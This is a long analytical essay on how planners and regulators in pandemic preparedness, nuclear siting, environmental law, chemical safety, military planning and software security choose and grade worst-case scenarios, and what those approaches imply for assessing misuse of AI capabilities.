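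The influenza plan was inadequate even though it assumed a much deadlier pandemic than the one that came. Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and officials virtually abandoned it when the new disease arrived. Hallett particularly criticises the country's lack of a system it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected.

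In its summary of the report, NHS Providers (2024) lists the flaws that the Inquiry found in the government's risk assessment. The first is relying too much on a single scenario, and the second is planning to deal with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. The two may be connected. A scenario in which half the population falls ill encourages planners to ask where to treat the sick and bury the dead, but not how to prevent the illness, because the scenario assumes it will happen.

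To prepare, planners therefore needed to know how the harm would come about and at what point somebody could interrupt it, as well as how large the worst case was. Two AI capabilities with the same maximum credible harm could likewise need quite different safeguards.

Focusing on the worst case may also have slowed decisions. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, Lord Sedwill, who was cabinet secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry in 2023 that the government had been slow to act decisively because it paid too much attention to how likely the reasonable worst case was, and too little to what was likely to happen. In early 2020 the likely outcome was already bad enough to justify action, whether or not the worst case followed.

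### One scenario or several

One remedy is to write more than one scenario for each risk, as the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended after consulting more than 130 people and organisations that use or contribute to the national assessment. Its reviewers argued that a single scenario can hide much of the total risk, since other versions of the same event may have very different likelihoods and impacts. They also questioned whether a country ready for the worst version is ready for milder ones, and the experience of 2009 and 2020 supports that doubt.

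The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar conclusion in 2024. It recommended that the UK's governments move away from "reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios" and assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. It wanted them to consider how to prevent emergencies as well as cope with them, and to take account of what the country can actually do.

The Royal Academy of Engineering favours using several scenarios for each risk, but accepts that good ones need a great deal of data and expert time. With nearly 90 risks in the register, even three scenarios each would mean writing, challenging and scoring more than 250. Its reviewers also warn that people who see several scenarios may assume that these are the only possible futures, or that one of them (probably the one in the middle) is the most likely. Readers need a probability for each scenario to avoid these mistakes, but for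 attacks, probabilities are the estimates officials have least confidence in.

The government has accepted part of the argument. In its January 2025 reply to the Inquiry, quoted by Civil Service World, it agreed that planning should not rest "in isolation on a single reasonable worst-case scenario" and promised to mention variations more prominently. It had already allowed extra scenarios where the impacts or planning needs differed substantially, which is why the register has separate entries for tidal, river and surface-water flooding. In an update that July, the UK government (2025) said it would begin reviewing the method late in the year. It had also set up a programme of expert advisers to challenge the assumptions behind each assessment.

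The pandemic entry now addresses the mistake of 2019 by covering "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for an unknown pathogen that could cause a future pandemic. A severe scenario therefore no longer depends on the disease being influenza. The method otherwise looks much the same. Officials still based the 2026 register on reasonable worst cases, and UKHSA wrote one for each risk in its own assessment.

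The Royal Academy of Engineering has proposed a bigger change, which is to replace the usual chart of impact against likelihood with one of impact against preparedness. For each risk, planners would estimate the harm in a range of scenarios and then judge how well the country could cope. The most urgent risks would be those with high impact and poor preparation, and their positions on the chart should improve as the country prepares for them. The academy tested the idea on flooding with officials from the environment department and the Environment Agency, and by July 2025 the government had begun working with the academy on a pilot.

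With this approach, planners don't have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, which makes it attractive for new kinds of attack. But they still need some idea of likelihood, because a country has a limited budget and could otherwise spend as much on a remote danger as on one it will almost certainly face. The academy's reviewers concede that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards, where the records are good, and for any emergency in which the country could not expand its response quickly.

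## How do other fields decide which worst cases count?

British planners rely mostly on expert judgement to separate plausible disasters from far-fetched ones. Regulators and planners in other fields have tried to write rules for making this distinction. Two of these rules, one for nuclear reactors and one in American environmental law, had serious problems because of how they treated likelihood.

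### Nuclear reactors and Farmer's curve

In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators used the maximum credible accident to decide how close to a town a company could build a nuclear reactor. Engineers chose the worst accident they considered believable, calculated how much radioactive material would escape, and estimated the dose to people nearby. The Atomic Energy Commission's 1962 siting rules limited the estimated whole-body dose to 25 rem (250 millisieverts) for a person at the edge of the site during the first two hours of the release. Engineers usually assumed a substantial meltdown of the core inside a containment building that stayed intact apart from small leaks.

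Regulators intended this accident as an upper limit, but the limit depended on what engineers considered credible. If they judged that the containment building could not credibly fail, the analysis left out the accidents that would kill the most people. In 1957 the commission had estimated that one such accident, a large release in very unfavourable weather with no containment, could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. It put the probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, a range too wide to help decide whether the accident was credible.

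F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, objected to this approach in two 1967 papers. He argued that no sharp line separates credible accidents from incredible ones. Accidents generally become rarer gradually as they become more severe, so a rule that draws such a line can require full protection against one accident and none against a nearly identical one.

Farmer proposed a graph instead. The horizontal axis shows the size of a release and the vertical axis shows how often it happens, and each step on either axis is a factor of ten. A downward-sloping line sets the highest acceptable frequency for each size. Engineers plot every accident they can identify and improve the design if any point lies above the line. They only have to show that each accident is rare enough for its size, so they never have to call one incredible.

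The slope of the line determines how much extra weight large accidents get. If a release ten times larger had to be ten times rarer, every point on the line would have the same expected release per year. Farmer made his line steeper, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. That difference reverses the ranking of the hypothetical capabilities A and B. Each year, A leads to one attack that causes 10,000 units of harm, while B leads to 600 attacks that cause 30 units each. On the shallower line, B's attacks exceed the limit by 1.8 times as much as A's 10,000-unit attack does, but on a line as steep as Farmer's, A's attack exceeds it by about ten times as much as B's attacks do.

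If engineers compare each accident with the line separately, they could split one accident into ten rarer variants that all fall below it. The UK Ministry of Defence warns about this "accident splitting". Adding up all the accidents prevents it. Okrent (1975), a letter that cites Farmer's papers, describes the frequency of releases of each size c with a function g(c), which analysts obtain from a detailed study of faults in the reactor. The total release per year is then R = ∫ c g(c) dc, taken over all sizes. But R is an average, so it doesn't give large accidents the extra weight that Farmer's steeper line gave them.

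From the 1970s, regulators increasingly used probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers trace the sequences of failures that could follow an initial fault, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and combine the results. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 strengthened the case for this method because it began with ordinary equipment faults and operators' mistakes, whereas designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a probabilistic study of five American plants and compared the results with its safety goals.

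The older approach survived alongside the new one, and nuclear plants still have to withstand a specified set of "design-basis" accidents. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five industries similarly combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks.

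### The worst-case rule in American environmental law

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations for cases where an agency couldn't obtain important information, or could do so only at exorbitant cost. The agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to publish a worst-case analysis and say how likely that outcome was.

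The official record contains no explanation of why the council chose a worst case. In its proposal to repeal the rule (Federal Register, 1985), the council concluded that the rule's apparent purpose was to stop agencies from giving uncertain harms no weight. In a 1983 case about a planned oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, for example, a federal appeals court held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse the possibility of a tanker losing its entire cargo in the bay, however unlikely that was.

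The rule set no limit on how far agencies had to go. Many people told the council that anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, wrote that it was "not surprising that no one knows how to do a worst case analysis". In a 1984 case, a court ordered the Bureau of Land Management to assume in its analysis that certain forest herbicides could cause cancer in humans. The bureau protested that this would be guesswork, because no credible data showed that the herbicides could cause cancer at any dose. The council agreed that such conjecture was useless to decision-makers and the public. However, the bureau had an interest in continuing to spray, and a lack of evidence can mean that nobody has looked hard enough.

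The council had first tried to solve the problem with a probability threshold. In 1983 it proposed guidance that would have required a worst-case analysis only for impacts that passed an initial test of likelihood. Yost, in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983), objected that an agency that could not or would not find out the facts should at least "take a look at the worst that might happen before it plunges ahead". The threshold would also have required agencies to judge probability in the very cases where they lacked information. The council withdrew the guidance in 1984.

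The council's final rule, published in the Federal Register (1986), used a standard of evidence instead. When information was missing, agencies had to say so, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the likely effects with generally accepted methods. They only had to consider "reasonably foreseeable" impacts, but the council expressly included catastrophes with a low probability. The analysis of a catastrophe needed credible scientific support, could not rest on "pure conjecture", and had to satisfy the courts' "rule of reason", under which agencies need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences. Agencies also had to include responsible opposing views.

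When asked to delete the word "credible" from its 1986 rule, the council cited a dictionary definition, "capable of being believed", and replied that information unworthy of belief did not belong in an impact statement. It also dropped the requirement that agencies state a probability, although it encouraged them to include one when the figure was fairly reliable. The new rule was stricter about evidence than the one it replaced but less strict about likelihood, so a reader could learn that scientific evidence supported the possibility of a catastrophe without learning whether its chance was one in ten or one in a million.

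In *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, Weiss reads the new rule as a probability threshold. This seems too strong, because the text covered very unlikely catastrophes if the science supported them. But the rule may have worked partly that way in practice, since scientists usually have more evidence about common events than rare ones.

In 1989, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens* that the old duty had not survived the repeal. It reversed an appeals court, which had held that the duty survived in a case about a proposed ski resort in Washington State and its effect on a mule deer herd. The appeals court believed that the 1978 rule had merely written down what earlier cases already required. The Supreme Court found that those cases had required agencies to describe uncertain harms, but not necessarily through a worst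 case, and that the Act itself did not require one either.

Neither version is still in force. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finished repealing all the council's regulations under the Act, because the council had concluded that it lacked authority to bind other agencies. The Act, as amended in 2023, still uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable".

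The 1986 rule is a useful precedent for the AI laws in California and the European Union, which also refer to foreseeable risks. Courts interpreting those laws don't have to follow American environmental law, but the rule shows that regulators can treat a rare catastrophe as foreseeable if they have credible evidence that it could happen.

### Two chemical releases for two purposes

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1996) requires many chemical plants to analyse both a worst case and a more likely accident. It introduced this requirement in its Risk Management Program, which covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances.

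For the worst case, operators assume the loss of the largest amount held in a single vessel or pipe. They may account for administrative limits on that amount, such as a rule against filling a tank completely, according to SAFTENG's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*. They do not have to explain what would cause the release. According to EPA's *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario*, the calculation for toxic substances follows fixed assumptions, and expected causes do not affect the result.

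This avoids the main problem with the 1978 environmental rule. Nobody can keep making the scenario worse by adding variables, because the regulator has fixed them and the tank holds a limited amount. Inspectors can also compare two plants without wondering whether one operator imagined a worse scenario than the other. The scenario is still not a true maximum, since an explosion or an attack could rupture several tanks at once.

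The EPA uses the worst case partly to decide how much regulation a process needs. If even the worst release could not affect the public, the process can qualify for minimal requirements. Other processes generally need a fuller hazard assessment, a prevention programme and emergency plans. The improbability of the worst case matters little here, because if the worst release would be harmless, the regulator need not worry about smaller ones either.

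Operators of the more dangerous processes must also analyse an alternative release scenario. EPA's *Criteria for selecting alternative release scenarios* requires it to be more likely than the worst case and to reach an endpoint outside the site, unless no such scenario exists. An endpoint is a level of toxic concentration, heat or blast pressure at which people could suffer serious harm. The regulation, as reproduced by the compliance-guide publisher J. J. Keller (2022), requires at least one alternative scenario for each toxic substance and one to represent all flammable substances.

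Operators have more freedom with the alternative scenario. EPA notes in *Calculating release rates and quantities for alternative release scenarios* that it does not prescribe exactly how to calculate the size and rate of the release. Operators can also count safety systems that have to activate, such as automatic shut-off valves, while in the worst case they can count only passive protections, such as a wall around a tank. The alternative scenario therefore gives local emergency services a more realistic accident to prepare for. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Offsite consequence analysis*, operators of these processes submit both kinds of scenario, so regulators can see how far apart they are.

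At most plants, a small leak that never leaves the site is probably far more common than the alternative release, but operators can't choose such a leak as their alternative release if a larger one could reach the public. For capability A, the closest equivalent to the alternative release is the most likely harm among successful attempts, which is 1 unit, rather than the median of all attempts, which is 0. This comparison is loose, because an operator can choose any release that qualifies, not only the most frequent one.

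In 1999 Congress restricted public access to the scenarios in the plants' reports because of concern that terrorists could use a searchable national collection to choose targets. AI developers face a similar conflict when they publish threat models. Outsiders need detail to judge whether a worst case is credible, but some of that detail could help an attacker.

### The enemy's most likely and most dangerous plans

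Military planners also prepare for two scenarios, but their opponent can choose between them. Since the 1970s, the U.S. Army has used a method called intelligence preparation of the battlefield, described in its *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019). Staff officers work out the enemy's possible courses of action and normally develop at least two in detail, the most likely one and the one most dangerous to their own side. Commanders often build the main plan around the most likely course and keep a reserve or a backup plan for the most dangerous.

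Officers are supposed to choose these two from a complete list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 2-01.3*, a manual for operations involving several armed services, tells them to identify the enemy's probable objectives, then list the full set of courses of action before evaluating and ranking each one. This order makes it harder to settle on the first frightening idea someone suggests.

Military planners use practical tests, rather than a minimum probability, to rule out far-fetched enemy courses of action. A guide in Armchair General, a military history magazine, lists five. A course must achieve the enemy's likely objective with the resources, time and space available, carry a risk that the enemy commander would accept, differ from the other options, and fit the enemy's doctrine. The most dangerous course that passes these tests is close to a maximum credible harm, but "credible" here means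 that the enemy could do it and might want to.

Military planners use likelihood mainly to rank an enemy's possible courses of action. If there are four, the most likely might have only a 30 percent chance, so a commander who prepared only for that one would usually be wrong. The ranking can also change in response to the plan, because an enemy who sees strong defences on the expected route has a reason to take another. Flood planners don't face an opponent who adapts to their defences.

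Military staff decide in advance which early signs would reveal the enemy's chosen course of action, and where to look for them. Bridging equipment moving towards a river, for example, might mean that an attack is coming across it. An AI developer could likewise decide in advance which patterns of use would suggest that attackers had moved from ordinary fraud to something much more harmful.

### Severity scores for software flaws

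Software security teams have far more practice at grading worst cases than the other fields, because researchers report tens of thousands of flaws a year. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, 18,325 flaws were published in 2020 and 29,065 in 2023. Many organisations grade them from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which dates from 2005 and is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. In the current specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score "assumes the reasonable worst-case impact" across the settings where people use the software.

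The phrase resembles the British one, but FIRST uses it to exclude unreasonable software settings, whereas British planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. Under FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1, scorers assume that the software has whatever settings the attack requires, provided those settings are reasonable. They reject a scenario in which the owner has deliberately disabled security features or used settings that the manufacturer said never to use. They need not consider how many owners have the vulnerable settings, so a flaw that affects one customer in 10,000 can receive the same base score as one that affects everybody.

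Missing information can also raise a software flaw's severity score. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a national database of software flaws and assumes the worst case when a manufacturer withholds the details needed for scoring. This may encourage manufacturers to disclose more, but a high score can then mean either that a flaw is dangerous or that nobody outside the company knows much about it.

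FIRST has tried to stop people from treating severity as risk. A section heading in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". Yet Sophos notes that organisations commonly use CVSS scores to decide which flaws to repair first. Sophos also cites research in which the median organisation could fix only 15 percent of its open flaws in any given month. If more than 15 percent have very high scores, staff can't use severity alone to decide where to begin, and they may spend the month on flaws that no attacker uses while criminals exploit one with a moderate score.

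One remedy is to adjust the base score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* treats the base score as a starting point that assumes no protective measures, and has customers refine it with information about current threats and their own systems. Refining it takes time, while the base score is free and already published. *Quick Reference Cheatsheet*, a summary for security staff, calls base scores "worst-case estimates — not your answer".

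FIRST publishes a separate score for likelihood, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. Researchers introduced it in 2019, and it now estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The model is trained on records of real attacks and produces new estimates daily. A security team might see that one flaw has a severity of 9.8 and a 0.1 percent chance of attack, while another has a severity of 7 and a 60 percent chance. The team would probably repair the second flaw first, even though it is less severe.

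### What works against a deliberate attacker

The rules differ most in what they do about likelihood.

| Rule | Cases excluded | Treatment of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum credible accident | Accidents that engineers consider incredible | One cut-off, often with no stated figure |
| Farmer's curve | None | A maximum frequency for each size of release |
| US worst-case analysis, 1978 | None stated | Agencies had to indicate the probability |
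| "Reasonably foreseeable" impacts, 1986 | Conjecture without credible scientific evidence | Agencies could state a probability but did not have to |
| Worst-case chemical release | Losses from more than one vessel or pipe | None |
| Alternative chemical release | Releases that stay on site, if others would reach the public | More likely than the worst case |
| Enemy courses of action | Actions the enemy could not or would not take | A ranking |
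| CVSS base score | Unreasonable software settings | Left to other scores |

Methods that depend on failure rates are the hardest to apply to misuse. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail by chance once in 1,000 uses. Both will fail together about once in a million uses, which an engineer might reasonably consider not credible. But an attacker who has learned how to defeat both can make them fail together every time. A low probability of chance failure is therefore a poor reason to exclude a scenario in which someone is trying to cause the failure.

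AI systems make failure rates harder to estimate even without an attacker. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that traditional assessments typically rely on historical data and on dividing a system into well-understood parts. An electrical engineer can combine the failure rates of generators and transformers, but a modern AI model has no comparable parts. They propose estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten. An assessor could plot these bands on a graph like Farmer's, but could not tell whether a risk was acceptable if its band crossed the line.

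Firm guarantees, the other half of nuclear safety, are also hard to apply to AI. Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to combine guarantees with probability estimates, as other industries do, but concede that today's AI systems are too opaque to support strong guarantees. A nuclear engineer can calculate whether a wall will withstand a given pressure, whereas an AI developer whose safeguard blocks 1,000 test attempts still can't be sure it will block others.

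The 1986 evidence standard carries over better because assessors can apply it without a history of similar attacks. It is stricter than OpenAI's "plausible" criterion, which requires someone to identify a causal path to severe harm but doesn't expressly require assessors to publish responsible opposing views. A developer that published those views would make it easier for outsiders to question its choice of worst case. The standard would work less well for new kinds of attack, where experts may have little evidence and governments may keep some of it secret.

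Developers could also fix their assumptions, as the chemical rules do, by assuming the same attacker skill, budget and time for every model they test. This would make results comparable, but it would not produce an upper limit on harm. A tank can release only what it holds, while the damage from an AI-assisted attack depends on the target, the number of attackers and how quickly others respond.

The military tests of what an enemy can do and wants to do suit deliberate misuse because they account for the attacker's choices. They work best against one army with a known commander and doctrine. An AI developer has to consider many possible attackers who may have nothing in common. It can't exclude a scenario just because most of them would find it too risky or pointless, since one attacker who doesn't might be enough to cause the harm.

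Separate scores for severity and likelihood would help prevent people from mistaking a possible catastrophe for a probable one. But analysts need frequent attacks to estimate likelihood. Capability B leads to about 50 successful attacks a month, so they could soon estimate the rate and notice if it changed. Capability A causes its 10,000-unit result about once a year on average. Analysts would most likely see no cases in a month, and attackers could change their methods long before there were enough cases to estimate a rate.

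## Why grade a capability by the worst credible outcome?

An assessor who grades a capability by its worst credible outcome gives great weight to an outcome that probably won't happen in any single attempt. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and complains that well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. Farmer drew much the same principle as a line on a graph. The principle gives assessors a reason to examine rare disasters, but they need further reasons to base the whole grade on one.

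### A few attacks cause much of the harm

If rare events account for much of the total harm, a grade based on ordinary events will leave much of it out. The best statistical evidence that they do comes from terrorism. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. The average attack killed 4.35 people, but the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, about 7 percent of all the deaths in the data.

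Among attacks that killed at least 12 people, the death tolls closely followed a power law: the frequency of attacks that killed x people was proportional to x^(−α), with α about 2.4. On this curve, an attack at least ten times deadlier is about 25 times rarer, a slightly gentler slope than the one Farmer drew for reactors.

The exponent also determines how far apart the typical and average attacks are. If m is the smallest attack that the curve covers, then:

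- the median is 2^(1/(α−1)) × m, or about 1.6m
- the mean is (α−1)/(α−2) × m, or 3.5m.

Among attacks that kill at least 10 people, the median attack kills about 16 and the average attack kills 35. 17 percent of attacks are deadlier than the average. The worst 1 percent, which each kill about 270 people or more, cause 27 percent of the deaths.

A power law with an exponent below 3 also has infinite variance. Real death tolls are finite, but the average of a record still settles very slowly, because one new attack can shift it a long way. A record of 50 attacks from this curve has a 60 percent chance of containing none from the worst 1 percent. The average from such a record would probably be too low, as with a small trial of capability A.

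Later studies found similar patterns. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) used a database of more than 190,000 attacks and found heavy-tailed casualty distributions in the countries with the most deaths. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) found that a power law also fits deaths per attack in individual cities.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the September 11 attack was a freak event. They removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, fitted curves to the rest, and estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance, depending on the curve, of at least one attack that large over the period. The largest remaining attack killed about 500 people, so a planner who treated it as the worst case would have prepared for less than a fifth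 of the deaths in New York.

One objection is that nobody knows the shape of the curve at its far end. Clauset and Woodard estimated a chance of 30 to 35 percent using the power law, but 19 and 11 percent using two curves that eventually fall faster, and they could not tell from the data which curve was right.

A more serious objection is that the argument supports grading by the average at least as well as grading by the maximum. If the worst 1 percent of attacks cause 27 percent of the deaths, a grade based on the maximum leaves out the attacks that cause the other 73 percent. A power law also has no maximum, so the worst case depends on the assessor's cut-off for rarity. Ignoring anything rarer than one severe attack in 1,000 gives a worst case of about 1,400 deaths, while a cut-off of one in 10,000 gives about 7,200.

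Defenders of the worst case can reply that a short record gives a poor estimate of the average too, so an assessor who wants a sensible average still has to think about the largest events directly, including some that have never happened. This is a convincing reason to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't show that the worst case should be the grade. The reply also counts heavily against using the median, which would stay at 16 deaths however bad the worst attacks became.

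### A small chance taken many times

The worst result of capability A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in one attempt. Over a year with 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that it occurs at least once is 63 percent, because the chance that every attempt avoids it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one occurrence would be about 10 percent with 100 attempts and almost 100 percent with 10,000.

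The September 11 estimate works the same way. On Clauset and Woodard's main power-law curve, a deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least as many people as died in New York. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one that deadly was about 30 percent.

An AI system could make a catastrophe more likely by increasing the number of attacks, even if it made no individual attack worse. The number of deadly terrorist attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8 percent. Using a power law, Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021 at 12 percent with 400 deadly attacks a year, 46 percent with 2,000 and 94 percent with 10,000. The typical attack is equally severe in all three scenarios,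 so a developer who looked only at the typical attack would miss the difference in risk.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of causing a disaster and that the results of different attempts are independent. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that statisticians who discussed the terrorism estimate questioned whether attacks meet these conditions. AI misuse may meet them even less well, because many attackers could use the same model, follow the same advice and run into the same obstacle.

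Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a certain kind of AI-assisted attack can cause a disaster at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. The overall chance per attempt is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 attempts is about 10 percent, instead of the 63 percent it would be if the attempts were independent. In the extreme case, the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for everyone and otherwise works for nobody, so attempts after the first don't raise the chance of a disaster.

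Although this is a good reason to distrust the 63 percent, it doesn't justify ignoring the outcome, because a 10 percent chance in a year is still far above the minimum that British planners set. The average number of disasters is also one per 1,000 attempts in all three cases. When attempts share obstacles, disasters cluster, so a year without any is more likely, but a year with one will probably have several. Attempts can also influence each other. Other attackers could learn what to do from one success, or the developer could notice it and might then block the method.

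The definition of an attempt also matters. The terrorism figures include only attacks that killed someone, so they leave out failed plots. If an assessor took a 1 in 1,000 chance based on serious attempts and multiplied it by the number of suspicious questions users type into a chatbot, they would badly overestimate the danger.

### Attackers choose and adapt

Military planners already assume that an enemy will adapt to their defences. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorists also adapt, so methods designed for reactor accidents give poor advice about terrorism. They were responding to Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster.

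In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to succeed, so he chooses the third. Even if the experts' ranking was sensible, publishing it made it wrong by changing the attacker's choice.

Secrecy doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can learn things that the defender can't. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who will choose one of two targets, say a northern and a southern port. An attack has a 30 percent chance of success at the northern port and a 60 percent chance at the southern one. A successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which would cut deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which would cut deaths at either to 200,000.

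A conventional analysis predicts an attack on the southern port and recommends protecting only that one. On these figures, that is the better choice if the attacker can't learn anything new, with 60,000 expected deaths against 120,000 for protecting both ports. But the attacker might find out in advance whether the southern attack would work, and go north if it wouldn't. Protecting only the southern port then leads to 180,000 expected deaths, while protecting both leads to 144,000. If the attacker can investigate both ports, and prefers the northern one when both attacks would work, the figures are 342,000 and 144,000.

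Past success rates can mislead the defender as well. Brown and Cox give hypothetical figures for two methods of attack:

| Attackers | Successes with method 1 | Successes with method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Method 2 works better for both groups, but a defender who has only the bottom row will think method 1 is about four times as likely to succeed, because the elite attackers hardly ever used method 2. If the defender blocks method 1 and the elite attackers switch, their success rate will nearly double. An AI system could have a similar effect by drawing skilled attackers to a method that only incompetent ones had tried before. The method's past record would then greatly understate the danger.

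Telling analysts to consider what attackers know is not enough, because the analysts may have no way to find out. In a later reply, Brown and Cox say this advice could be "worse than useless".

The stability of the terrorism data is evidence against taking this argument too far. Death tolls followed the same power law for 40 years, even as attackers adopted new weapons and tactics, the Cold War ended, suicide attacks spread and many terrorist groups disappeared. If attackers' choices made past frequencies worthless, that pattern should have changed. Clauset and Woodard also got a similar estimate for a September 11-sized attack when they used only data from before 1998. Adaptation may change the attackers, targets and methods without much changing the mix of small and large attacks.

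Past stability is less reassuring when attackers' tools change. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that technology probably affects the severity of attacks and that their assumption of a stable process is unlikely to hold in the long term. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, objects more generally to predicting rare events from past history alone. A capable AI system could make the old pattern a bad guide, though nobody can tell from the old data whether it will.

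Adaptation also doesn't mean that attackers will choose the most harmful option. The attacker in the ports example wants only to succeed, and many real attackers may prefer something familiar and reliable. Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities the attacker might plausibly be acting on, calculating the expected loss for each, and choosing the defence that keeps the highest of these losses as low as possible. In the example, that means protecting both ports lightly. The method assumes the worst about what the attacker knows, but it doesn't plan for the single worst outcome, because it still averages over whether the attack succeeds. It therefore supports caution about likelihood more than it supports grading by maximum harm.

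### Harm that nobody can undo

When a harm is small and frequent, a developer who underestimates it can see the damage and strengthen the safeguards. Averaging also makes sense for such harms, because good and bad results tend to balance out over many cases. But after an attack that kills millions, stronger safeguards would not undo the deaths, and good results in other cases would not make up for them. OpenAI's framework reflects this concern by considering whether a harm would be instantaneous or irremediable.

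The maximin rule is the simplest way to build this concern into a decision. The decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely the outcomes are. An assessor who followed the rule would need to know only the worst credible outcomes of releasing a capability and of restricting it.

The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose rules that protected the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi rejected the argument in a review of the book, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), arguing that the rule leads to absurd decisions. Suppose a New Yorker must choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly there to take it. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death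 in a plane crash, so maximin requires the dull job, however safe the flight and however good the other job.

Harsanyi argues that the rule's underlying mistake is to let behaviour depend entirely on a very unlikely event, no matter how small its probability. An AI developer who followed the rule strictly could not release a model with a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping to start a pandemic, even if the model would almost certainly help to cure several diseases.

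Rawls had not proposed maximin as a general rule, and in 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used his restrictions to defend a limited version for environmental policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four conditions in Gardiner's version:

- The decision-makers can't know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
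- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's example is a choice between two offers. One leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second offer if they had no idea of the probabilities. Harsanyi's example doesn't count against this version, because the risk of a plane crash is well known and the better job matters a great deal to the person choosing.

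However, the restricted rule may be too weak to be useful. Harsanyi held that maximin is sensible only when it leads to almost the same choice as maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by probability). *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, discusses a related objection that the rule is trivial if it applies only when safety costs almost nothing. Sunstein thinks real policy disputes are rarely like that, and notes that two standard examples of catastrophic risk, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now seem badly out of date.

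But Sunstein rejects the common charge that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk, because the charge assumes people can assign probabilities. He would still use the rule when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and choosing safety doesn't cause very large losses. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) includes intermediate versions of the precautionary view that give the worst outcome extra weight without ignoring the others.

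### Does AI misuse meet Gardiner's conditions?

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, calls AI a "prime example" of a technology that justifies maximin, because its future is uncertain and most experts in the field see a substantial risk of catastrophe. But he also argues that experts can roughly estimate the risk by looking at past events and multiplying the probabilities of each step. The better those estimates are, the less AI meets Gardiner's first condition. Tokson is mainly concerned with AI systems that escape human control, so his argument doesn't transfer directly to misuse.

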